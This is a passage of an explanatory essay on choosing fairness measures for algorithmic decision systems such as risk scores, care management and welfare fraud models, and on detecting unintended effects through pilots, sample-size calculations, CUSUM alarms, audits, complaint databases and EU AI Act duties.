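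Recall has its own difficulties, as the care management case shows. A hospital with few places would answer that the programme helps people and can reach only a small fraction of them, and the tree would lead it to equal recall, which is the same as equal false negative rates. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, tried this on a synthetic copy of the data from the study of Optum's algorithm, with places for about 1,000 patients:

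| Rule | Black patients enrolled | High-cost patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol those most likely to have high costs | 205 | 758 |
| The same, with equal false negative rates | 113 | 747 |

The fairness rule nearly halved the number of Black patients enrolled and also identified fewer high-cost patients. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the first rule missed a smaller share of the high-cost patients among them. Equalising the miss rates therefore meant setting a higher threshold for Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern was reversed, and the same fairness rule increased Black enrolment.

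A hospital that distrusted cost as a record of need would have left this branch earlier, at the question about trusting the labels. But the hospitals that used the software generally did trust cost. A tree's recommendation is only as reliable as its user's answers, and City of Amsterdam makes it too easy to answer that the labels can be trusted by telling developers that this is true of most datasets.

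### Deciding what people are responsible for

Philosophers who write about equal opportunity distinguish people's circumstances, such as race or parents' income, from what people are responsible for, which they often call effort. Those who make the same effort should have the same prospects. Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2019), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding Fair ML*, showed that several formal definitions are versions of this principle, with different things standing in for effort:

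- Equal selection rates suit the view that the people being compared do not differ in anything for which they are responsible.
- Equal false positive and false negative rates suit the view that people are responsible for the true outcome, such as whether they repay a loan.
- Equal predictive value corresponds to a "luck egalitarian" theory, with the model's prediction standing in for effort.

Luck egalitarians note that circumstances affect effort too. A student with an evening job who studies ten hours a week may work harder than most of her classmates, while a student from a comfortable home who studies fifteen hours may be average among his. A luck egalitarian would compare the students' ranks within their own groups. It seems odd to treat a prediction as effort, since people are not obviously responsible for what a model predicts about them, but the mapping at least makes that assumption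 visible.

Anyone who defends equal error rates in Broward County on these grounds must believe that defendants are responsible for whether the police rearrest them. This is fairly plausible for robbery, but much less so for drug possession, where arrests depend heavily on where the police look. On this theory, the county should therefore first have reconsidered what to predict. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, because the racial mix of people arrested for it is close to the mix of offenders that victims report.

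The theory does not settle what people are responsible for, which political parties often dispute. It also fits medicine poorly, because a hospital should not ask whether Beth's diabetes is her own fault before offering her a nurse. The choice of assumption still matters in practice. Heidari and colleagues found in an experiment that a measure whose moral assumptions do not hold can seriously harm the disadvantaged group.

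### Comparing consequences instead of imposing a formula

Corbett-Davies and colleagues think it is a mistake to impose any formula. They propose that an organisation list the outcomes it cares about, estimate how each feasible policy would affect them, and choose a policy by comparing the results.

Their main illustration is a simulated college with one million applicants and places for a quarter of them. Applicants from one racial group have had fewer educational opportunities and have lower test scores on average. Everyone on the admissions committee wants well-prepared students and more students from this group, but they disagree about how to balance these goals. The researchers tested five formal definitions of fairness, all based on causal reasoning. For every policy that satisfied any of these definitions, they could find another that did better on both goals, so every committee member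 would prefer the alternative, however they weighed the two.

Counterfactual fairness produced the strangest result, because the college could satisfy it only by holding a lottery. The definition requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance across all the ways that applicant might have turned out if their race were different. Suppose they could have had any test score, with some scores more likely than others. If an applicant has the highest chance of anyone, the average can match it only if every possible applicant of the other race has that same chance. The same reasoning then applies to applicants of the first race, so everyone ends up with a 25% chance.

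The theorem behind the simulation is narrower than the paper's general message, because it covers only definitions that impose several conditions at once. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that policies that equalize selection rates or false positive rates can sometimes be among the best. The best policies in their model also generally use a separate cut-off for each racial group. In 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race, so an American college would have to compare only lawful policies, and the formal definitions might look better against those.

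Even so, looking at consequences can reveal things that a fairness formula would miss. In the care management data, the researchers estimated how much the programme would help each patient, and this was almost unrelated to the patient's number of chronic conditions (a correlation of 0.05). The estimate is rough because it came from a simple regression, but it suggests that even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients who would benefit most. For the kidney equation, this approach would have meant judging transplant referrals and drug doses separately, since a lower estimate of kidney function can help with one and harm with the other.

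One objection to this approach is that someone still has to weigh the consequences. In one experiment on the Broward data, equalising error rates spared 102 people a mistaken high-risk label but missed 110 more people whom the police later rearrested. If a high-risk label meant detention, the change would be worthwhile only if detaining someone needlessly is at least 1.08 times as bad as failing to detain someone who is later rearrested. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that such judgements are hard, but think it is better to make them openly. They are right that a formula does not avoid the judgement, because requiring equal error rates in this experiment means accepting that exchange without anyone having to defend it.

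A second difficulty is that organisations have to predict the consequences. Amsterdam expected its model to reduce investigations, but the pilot increased them. An outsider with the right counts can check whether two error rates are equal, but a general claim that a policy does more good than harm is harder to check, so an organisation can much more easily overrate its own policy. It therefore seems best to choose a policy for its expected consequences, then publish a few rates that would show whether the expectation was wrong.

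### Asking the people affected

People who have been through a benefits investigation know what it is like better than a data scientist does. Rodolfa and colleagues want affected people to take part in choosing the measure, along with data scientists and decision-makers. They expect people to find it hard to agree on a definition in the abstract, so they suggest showing them a menu of actual models. This is their example for a programme in which a false flag does harm:

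| Share of flags that are correct | Ratio of the groups' false discovery rates |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3 |
| 73% | 1.2 |
| 70% | 1.1 |
| 64% | 1.0 |

For every 100 people flagged, the first step towards equality adds two mistaken flags, and the last step adds six. People who disagree about the principle may still agree that the first step is worth taking.

Surveys show that people disagree about which definition of fairness is best. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 online workers to compare pairs of models for bail decisions. Each model was equal between racial groups in one respect and unequal in another. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but a sizeable minority strongly preferred the opposite. Even when most participants considered a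 model fair, they did not agree that it was better than a human judge. The City of Amsterdam cites research by Srivastava and colleagues (2019) as evidence that equal selection rates come closest to most people's idea of fairness. People's answers seem to depend a good deal on the options they are offered.

People can be clearer about a concrete trade-off. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, studied online advertisements for food assistance in California. Spanish speakers cost more to enrol, so a campaign that maximised enrolments per dollar reached few of them. The 1,532 Americans surveyed generally preferred to enrol fewer people in total if more of them were Spanish speakers. A survey like this could have helped Meta and the Justice Department, whose settlement did not set how much reach an advertiser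 should lose for a more balanced audience.

A workshop can do more than a survey. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how a food charity's donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped to build a model of their own priorities. A voting rule then combined the models to decide where each donation should go, so participants with different priorities did not have to agree.

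These methods still require judgement. Most online workers are not defendants, and a majority can vote for a rule that harms a minority. Asking the public about welfare is especially risky, because people who do not claim benefits overestimate how much claimants trust AI. Consultation also has to allow answers that the organisation does not want. Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to remove age from the model, but the city went ahead with the model despite the council's request to drop it.

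### Leaving the choice to law and standards

A law can stop organisations from picking whichever definition makes them look best, and elected lawmakers have more authority than a software vendor to decide whose complaint takes priority. But a law that names a measure requires it even where it fits badly, as New York City's does. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates. Where base rates differ, meeting that requirement would usually have ruled out equal predictive value. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that the bill never passed.

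The EU's AI Act (2024) leaves much more open. It does not prescribe a fairness measure or set a maximum acceptable gap. It classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk, and Article 10 requires their providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Under strict conditions, the Act allows providers to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, which they often cannot measure otherwise.

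Smart Check would probably have counted as high-risk under the Act, since a public authority used it to help decide who received welfare. Amsterdam had already examined the system's data for bias and tried to correct it. The Act would also have required the city to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system, but it does not specify whether to equalise false positive shares or false discovery rates.

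European standards bodies are drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to support the Act. Once the EU recognises such a standard, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A standard can reasonably specify how to measure bias and record the results, but it is much less clear that a technical committee should decide whether an honest applicant's complaint matters more than that of someone the model has flagged.

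The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This gives organisations more time before they must show regulators how they dealt with bias, but they still have to comply with existing discrimination law in the meantime.

### Changing the institution, or not using a model

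Ben Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the conflict between fairness measures looks inescapable only because people study one decision in isolation. In the approach he calls substantive fairness, reformers also ask why the groups differ and why so much depends on the decision. They can then reduce the inequalities that cause different base rates, or the harm that a bad score can do.

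In Broward County, this would have meant asking why an arrest so often leads to jail before trial. If nearly everyone went home with a reminder of their court date, unequal false positive rates would matter far less. In the care management case, with more places, fewer patients would depend on their exact rank. These reforms do not change the mathematics, and a smaller gap might remain, but people would lose less because of it. The reforms also require money and political support that a hospital's data team does not have, so the team may still need to choose a measure in the meantime.

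*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reaches a stronger conclusion about systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and use those predictions to make decisions about them. It reviews 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examines eight consequential systems in detail. It lists seven faults, several of which appear in the cases here. Optum's target did not match the hospital's goal, the people Amsterdam's model assessed in live use differed from those in its training data, and borrowers may change their behaviour to raise a score. Even a good prediction may not help much in choosing what to do, since knowing who will miss a court date does not show whether jail or a bus ticket would work better.

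They found that their criticisms applied to all eight systems and that redesigning the systems would not easily fix the problems. They therefore want developers to have to show that such a system is not harmful. This would have been a good rule for Smart Check, whose developers tested it on real applicants before they had shown that it did better than the caseworkers.

The main reply is that the human alternative may be worse. Saleiro and colleagues tested this at an HIV clinic. The clinic could offer extra support to 10% of patients to stop them from dropping out of treatment. The researchers compared their model with a set of rules meant to mimic an expert's judgement. These are the shares of patients who dropped out among those that each method left without support:

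| Patients | Expert rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Women | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| White | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| Black | 7.7% | 7.2% |

The model did better for all four groups, and the racial gap shrank. It did not reduce the disparity between men and women, whose ratio stayed at 1.56, but it is hard to see who would gain if the clinic rejected it. The comparison would be stronger if it had used clinicians' actual decisions instead of rules that imitate them.

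The reply is weaker where the system punishes people, because there are usually options besides the model and the present process. Instead of replacing biased caseworkers with a model, a city can investigate fewer people or check a random sample. The clinic's model identified people for help they could presumably refuse, while Smart Check selected people for an investigation that could delay their income. It seems reasonable to demand much stronger evidence for uses like Smart Check, and to compare them with more alternatives.

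### How practitioners choose in fact

Most teams do not seem to follow any of these methods consistently. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 software practitioners across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025). Some initially confused fairness with accuracy. Participants described unclear definitions, little support for choosing measures and not enough time. Teams often gave fairness lower priority than the model's performance, deadlines and missing features.

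Vague instructions make this worse. Boufaied and colleagues quote a sample requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A developer cannot test that requirement, and taken literally, it would stop a lender from considering an applicant's income.

The available guidance does not help much. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) analysed 65 blog posts, reports and other non-academic documents. Most described fairness as non-discrimination or equal treatment, but definitions and practices varied. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 academic studies and found that they concentrated on methods and algorithms, especially ones that adjust a model's output after training. They paid less attention to the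 early stages of a project, when a team would choose its definition, and few involved industry.

Interviews with 26 people cannot show how common these habits are. People who agree to discuss fairness probably care about it more than most, so ordinary practice may be worse.

### What a written justification should contain

A written justification will not make a bad choice good, but it lets other people find the weak point. These items would have exposed most of the problems in the eight cases before anyone used the system:

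- **The decision and its alternatives.** The organisation should say what happens to a person who is selected, and why it rejected other options, including a change of policy or no model at all.
- **The target.** It should explain what the recorded outcome leaves out and for whom. A hospital that had to write "we use cost to represent need" might have asked who gets less care than they need.
- **The formula, written in counts.** Names are unreliable. City of Amsterdam's handbook calls the selection rate "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of flags that are correct. A team that looked up the name elsewhere would calculate the wrong thing.
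- **The groups and the permitted gap.** The document should list the groups compared, including combinations such as migrant women, and give a reason for the size of the gap it allows. Amsterdam would have had to notice that parents were not on its list.
- **The cost of each error.** The organisation should describe what a false positive and a false negative do to a person, and how many of one it would accept to avoid one of the other.
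- **The measures it did not choose.** It should publish their values too, so that people in the group with the stronger complaint on another measure can see it.
- **The people consulted.** It should record who took part, what they wanted and where they disagreed. If it overruled them, it should say why.
- **The present process.** The same measures, calculated for the staff or rules that the system would replace, show whether it is an improvement.
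- **The conditions for stopping.** The organisation should state in advance which results would make it change the definition or withdraw the system, and who has the authority to do so.

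## Ways of detecting unintended effects

An organisation that has set conditions for stopping still has to find out whether they hold. In the eight cases, the people running each system rarely discovered its side effects themselves.

| Unintended effect | Who found it | How | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal error rates in Broward's risk scores | Journalists | Matched scores with arrest records | 2016, for scores from 2013 and 2014 |
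| Sicker Black patients at the same care score | Academics | Compared scores with diagnoses and laboratory results | 2019, for patients from 2013 to 2015 |
| Delays for Black kidney patients | Medical researchers | Recalculated results without the race term | New equation 12 years after the old one |
| Reversed bias in Amsterdam's pilot | The city | Counted false flags by group | Within months |
| A wider gap for parents in Amsterdam | Journalists | Asked the city to run extra tests | After the pilot |
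| Gaps that pooled hiring audits hid | Academics | Tested each position in a vendor's records | 2026, for applications from 2018 to 2022 |
| Lower reach for Meta's housing advertisements | Academics | Bought pairs of advertisements | About two years after Meta's first results |
| Patrols that follow earlier patrols | Academics | Simulated a published algorithm | 2016, with police data up to 2011 |
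| Absurd historical pictures from Gemini | Users | Looked at them | About three weeks |

Amsterdam is the only operator in the table, and it found the problem quickly because it had planned to look for it. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. The table may understate how often operators find problems, since a company that finds and fixes one has little reason to announce it.

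Gemini's users noticed the problem within weeks because anyone could see what was wrong with a picture. A defendant sees only one risk score and cannot tell from it whether the same mistake happens more often to people of another race. To find out, someone has to collect many decisions and compare them by race.

### Before launch

The team should first measure the process that the system will replace, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers. It should also list the effects it would count as harm, including those that its fairness definition ignores. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), an audit method for medical risk models, identifies these effects by considering who reads a score and what each mistake leads to. For example, a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can miss a patient who needs antibiotics within hours, but nurses start to ignore an alarm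 that goes off too often. The hospital should therefore compare the share of cases missed in each group while holding the number of alarms fixed. Doctors, by contrast, use predicted probabilities of death when they talk with families about how far to continue treatment. If the model overestimates the risk for one group, those patients may get less care, so calibration matters more for these predictions.

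Finally, the team needs a stopping rule. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, Amsterdam would determine after its pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents. A stopping rule would have been more specific. For example, the city could have promised to end the pilot if the model flagged 20% more applicants than caseworkers did, or if any group's chance of a pointless investigation was 50% higher than another's. Officials who have spent years on a project will find it easier to agree to such a rule before they see the results.

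### Testing without consequences, then at random

Amsterdam sensibly began with a test that had no consequences for applicants. A test like this can reveal a serious problem before it harms anyone, but it cannot show how applicants and staff will react once the system is in use.

The pilot was less informative because, according to Lighthouse Reports, it left no caseworker decisions from the same period for comparison. The city could have sent odd-numbered applications to the model and even-numbered ones to caseworkers, much as the Dane County trial did with court cases. Any change in who applied that summer would then have affected both groups equally. A third group, screened by the model without its bias correction, would have shown whether the correction caused the new bias.

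A city can also introduce a model in stages, starting with perhaps 5% of applications. This limits the number of people exposed to a bad system, but it makes unequal treatment harder to detect because the first stages include so few people.

### How many people a pilot needs

Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of men and 12% of women. This is close to the 22% relative gap in Amsterdam's pilot. The number of people needed in each group to detect such a gap is approximately

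n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a gap that doesn't exist to 5%. The figure 0.84 gives an 80% chance, known as the power, of detecting a gap that does. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for animal disease research, describes these as the usual targets. With rates of 10% and 12%,

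n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,840.

The city would therefore need about 7,700 applicants, half of them women. For 90% power, which NIVEDI recommends for confirmatory studies, it would need more than 10,000.

Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of men and 12% of women. A pilot of 1,600 people, with 800 in each group, has only about a 25% chance of detecting this gap. If the model treated men and women identically, a difference of two points or more would still appear about one time in five. And if the pilot found exactly 10% and 12%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to +5 points, so the model might be fair to women or might wrongly flag them 50% more often than men.

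Larger gaps can be detected with far fewer people. A table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* lists 201 people per group to detect a difference between rates of 10% and 20%, and 64 for 10% and 30%. With 800 people in each group, a pilot can reliably detect a difference between 10% and about 15%. If one group has only 200 members and the other has 1,400, the smaller group's rate must reach about 18% for the pilot to reliably detect a difference from 10% in the larger group.

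The sample shrinks further when a measure applies only to some applicants. Roy and colleagues point out that comparing missed cases depends on how many people actually have the outcome. If 7% of the 1,600 welfare applications in a pilot deserve investigation, there are 112 such cases, or 56 in each of two equal groups. That is too few to reliably distinguish a false negative rate of 10% from one of 30%.

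When an audit finds no significant difference between groups, the system may be fair or the sample may be too small to reveal a gap. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest gap that an audit could detect for each group and marking a "no-power zone" where there is too little data to tell. This takes little work and would stop an organisation from presenting an inconclusive result as evidence of fairness. Amsterdam could also have kept a small pilot running longer, although more people would then have faced investigations while the city waited for an answer.

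### When a gap calls for action

An organisation that reacts to every gap will waste effort on noise, but waiting for certainty leaves people exposed to a system that may be harming them. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, August 2026) proposes choosing among four responses: correct the system, collect more data, monitor it or do nothing. The choice depends on the size of the gap, the uncertainty around it, the probability that it exceeds a level worth acting on, the number of relevant people in the smaller group, and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

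In simulations, a rule based only on the size of the gap raised a false alarm in 37% of the cases that needed no action and missed 16% of those that did. A new method reduced these figures to 4% and 5%. In 38 audits of standard datasets, the simple rule recommended a correction in 32 and the new method in only 8. In 20 of the remaining 30, the new method recommended collecting more data first.

Waiting for more data seems right when data are easy to collect and the harm is small. But a small minority may never supply enough data, so an organisation could keep collecting for years while the group's members bear the errors. The method also did poorly when serious bias was rare, because it became too cautious. Fan and Wang acknowledge this and suggest that rare but grave harms may justify precautions before the usual evidence is available. They have not tested the method on live decisions.

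Correcting a gap can also widen it. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026), Narla tested software that equalises selection rates by giving each group its own decision threshold, using 21 combinations of models and datasets. The correction reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had exceeded 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points.

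These counts make the correction look less reliable than it probably is. Four of the five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The test data for one dataset, from Broward County, included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a decision about one person could change the result completely. The fifth failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds using records that were not used to train the model. Roy and colleagues also chose thresholds on separate records, and in their simulations a similar correction narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs.

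The evidence that corrections harm nearly fair systems is thin, consisting of three cases from two lending datasets. The gap grew by only a tenth of a point in one case and by about two points at most. Still, it makes sense to check whether a problem exists before correcting it, and to test the corrected system on new people.

### A warning from small excesses

Once the system is in use, the team should calculate several measures for each group every month, including ones it did not tune the system to satisfy. Each monthly figure will be noisy, and repeated tests for a significant gap make a false alarm more likely. If a team tests its growing data five times, each time with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the overall risk is about 14%.

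A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, deals with this by adding up small excesses. Factories have long used it to notice a machine drifting out of adjustment. Each month,

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this month's gap − allowed gap − slack).

The alarm goes off when the sum passes a fixed level. Narla used an allowed gap of 10 percentage points, a slack of 1 and an alarm level of 10. With those settings, an invented series of monthly gaps might look like this:

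| Month | Gap in selection rates | Gap minus 11 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | 14 | +3 | 5 |
| 6 | 13 | +2 | 7 |
| 7 | 15 | +4 | 11, alarm |

No single month stands out, and a rule that reacted only to gaps above 15 points would not have raised an alarm. The sum never falls below zero, because otherwise a good year could offset a later problem and hide it. The slack keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends setting the slack at half the increase one wants to detect, so a slack of 1 suits an increase of two points.

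The alarm level determines how long people wait for a warning. At a level of 4, the alarm in the table would have gone off in month 5. At a level of 20, it would not have gone off until month 11, assuming the gap stayed at 14 points after month 7. But a low level produces more false alarms. Roy and colleagues measured this trade-off in 48 simulated runs, checking the gap after each batch of 1,200 patients:

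| Alarm level | Real shifts detected | Average delay, if detected | Average run before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 of 48 | 1.5 batches | 10 batches |
| Medium | 40 of 48 | 2.5 batches | 21 batches |
| High | 38 of 48 | 2.9 batches | 52 batches |

If a hospital sees 1,200 patients a month, the low setting would give a false alarm about every ten months and the high setting about every four years. The low setting seems better for sepsis, because a false alarm about fairness means some extra checking for the staff, while a delay could lead to deaths.

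Choosing an alarm level is harder than it appears from the table because the results differed between populations. In Roy and colleagues' simulation of three invented populations, all 27 false alarms at the medium level came from one population and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. An alarm level that works in one hospital may therefore be badly wrong in another, so each hospital should set its own level using data from its own patients.

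Even a well-chosen alarm can only use outcomes that are already known. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed the Broward data in date order, as if someone had been monitoring error rates from the start. The monitor reached no conclusion in the first two years, presumably because it takes that long to learn whether someone reoffends within two years. The paper describes this as a minor drawback because courts use such tools for a long time, but unfairness could affect defendants scored in those two years before the monitor detected it.

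### What the operator's records leave out

Often the outcome is never observed. A welfare office never learns what it would have found in the files it did not investigate, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Some lenders treat the people they accepted as if they were all the applicants, and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that this can be highly misleading, especially for fairness measures.

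Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and investigators find a problem in 60 of the 100 flagged files in both, so the groups look identical. But the false negative rate in either group could be anything from 0%, if none of the 900 unflagged files has a problem, to 94%, if all of them do. Suppose the investigators then check a random 300 of the unflagged files in each group and find 12 problems in the first and 24 in the second. Scaling up to all 900 gives about 36 missed cases in the first group and 72 in the second, so the false negative rates are about 38% and 55%.

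A random check of this kind is the best option where the operator can make it mild, for example by having someone read the file without contacting the applicant. A bank could similarly lend small sums to a random few of the people it would normally refuse. Where random checks would be too harmful, the operator can at least publish the range of possible values. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes methods that narrow this range by making assumptions about how the selection worked. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* instead predicts the missing outcomes with a second model, but that model also has to learn from the people who were selected. Selection rates can be calculated without outcomes, which is one reason to track them even when the organisation cares more about errors.

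Many operators also lack data on race or religion. Guessing these from surnames and postcodes can hide part of a gap between groups. It is usually better to ask people on a separate, voluntary form that caseworkers never see, and then calculate how much the people who did not answer could change the result. For small groups, the result may still be too uncertain to show whether there is a gap.

Some harms do not appear in the operator's files. A welfare office may record that an investigation found nothing, but not that the applicant borrowed money while waiting for a payment or decided never to apply again. Interviews with applicants can reveal such effects, and records from other sources can show how common they are.

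The mix of groups in the population can also change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines a system as fair if its results stay about the same when this happens. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. A model that selects both groups at the same rate has the same overall rate whatever the mix. The paper also offers a training method that keeps such differences small without needing to know the future mix.

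But this guarantee assumes that the makeup of each group stays the same. That assumption failed in Amsterdam, where problem files were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applications. There is no good substitute for repeating the measurements on current applicants and resetting the alarm when the results differ from earlier ones.

Finally, people may learn to satisfy the measure without fixing the problem. Narla describes a model that predicts which borrowers will default. It originally flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. After a fairness correction, the ratio was 0.97, which is close to parity. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, although only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase may have come from a change in how the software chose its thresholds,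 which Narla could not separate from the fairness correction. An organisation can guard against this problem by publishing the rates behind each ratio and letting outsiders choose some of the measures.

### What monitoring looks like in practice

Evidence that monitoring works is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 94 sources, including academic papers, company websites and surveys of practitioners. Of the 78 that present a method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled conditions, and only 9 report tests in live use. Many of the 45 are vendors' websites, so the figures partly reflect how companies advertise, though a buyer choosing a monitoring product would have little other information.

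Most tools monitor changes in the data, slow responses and unsafe outputs. Fewer monitor fairness or effects on users. None of the sources describes monitoring a whole system, from the incoming data to the effects on the organisation and its users. Tools are also much better at raising alarms than at explaining them. Difficulty tracing a fault to its cause is the most common problem, reported in 31 sources, followed by unclear responsibility or missing skills, reported in 30. Another 15 describe alarms that are so frequent or poorly set that engineers stop paying attention to them.

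An alarm is therefore useful only if a named person has the time to investigate it and the authority to stop the system. In Amsterdam, that person was the official responsible for social affairs, who ended the pilot. It would be useful to know how often alarms lead to such decisions elsewhere, but Naveed and colleagues found far more evidence about whether tools detect problems than about the tools' effects on people or organisations.

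### Outside audits

Outsiders found most of the side effects in the eight cases, so their access matters a great deal. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents at once, while elsewhere the newsroom had fought for more than a year to get similar material. The city also returned totals from the journalists' tests for eight demographic groupings, three datasets and two versions of the model, so outsiders could calculate measures that the city had not chosen. The newsroom suggests that other public bodies could use the arrangement as a template.

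This approach has two weaknesses. The work took months, and the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, although they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. A regulator could rely less on trust by inspecting a random sample of the original records.

An auditor without the operator's help can submit test cases and study the answers. This works best when repeated, because a company can change its model after an audit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) considers how to test over time, with a limited number of queries, whether the fairness gap exceeds an agreed tolerance. But an operator can make such tests harder to repeat, perhaps unintentionally, as Meta did when it changed the areas in its reports to advertisers.

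### Learning from complaints

People who suffer an unintended effect may complain long before an audit. Many complaints about the same system can prove discrimination, even though a single one rarely does. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) proposes a database to which people report bad experiences with a particular system. The administrator then tests whether any group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the system's users. Most existing AI incident databases instead catalogue prominent failures of many different systems.

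Suppose Group A makes up 20% of loan applicants but 35% of complaints, so it appears 1.75 times as often as expected. It may have suffered more harm, or its members may simply be readier to complain. If the number of complaints per harmed person in Group A is at most 1.25 times the average, then its risk of harm is at least

1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

The method can check the reports as they arrive without the extra false alarms that repeated testing usually causes. Dai and colleagues tried it on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions. It identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that originally revealed the problem.

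Using complaints to detect unintended effects assumes that all groups are equally likely to report harm. If a group suffers twice the average harm but its members are half as likely to report it, its share of the complaints will look normal. This is a realistic concern for welfare applicants, who may fear angering the office that pays them. Other people do not know that they have anything to report, such as a woman who never sees an advertisement for a flat. Complaints that cluster in one group are therefore good evidence of a problem, but a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

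### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Under Article 73, they must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it and tell the provider about serious incidents.

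Dai and colleagues also point to Articles 85 and 87, which deal with reports from individuals. Article 85 lets anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act complain to the market surveillance authority, and Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations.

Nobody knows yet how well these duties will work, since for uses such as hiring and benefits they start only in December 2027. One difficulty is that a provider has to report an incident only once it learns of one, and unequal error rates go unnoticed until someone compares the groups. The Act does not specify which fairness measures to track, how often, or how large a gap is too large. The provider may also lack the necessary data, because usually the employer or welfare office, not the provider, knows what happened to people afterwards.

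Regulators could make complaints more useful by grouping them by system and comparing the people who complain with the people the system affects. Drug regulators already combine individual reports of side effects and sometimes change their advice because of them. With a hiring tool, a regulator could compare complainants with applicants only if it knew the make-up of the applicant pool, which the employer may never have recorded.
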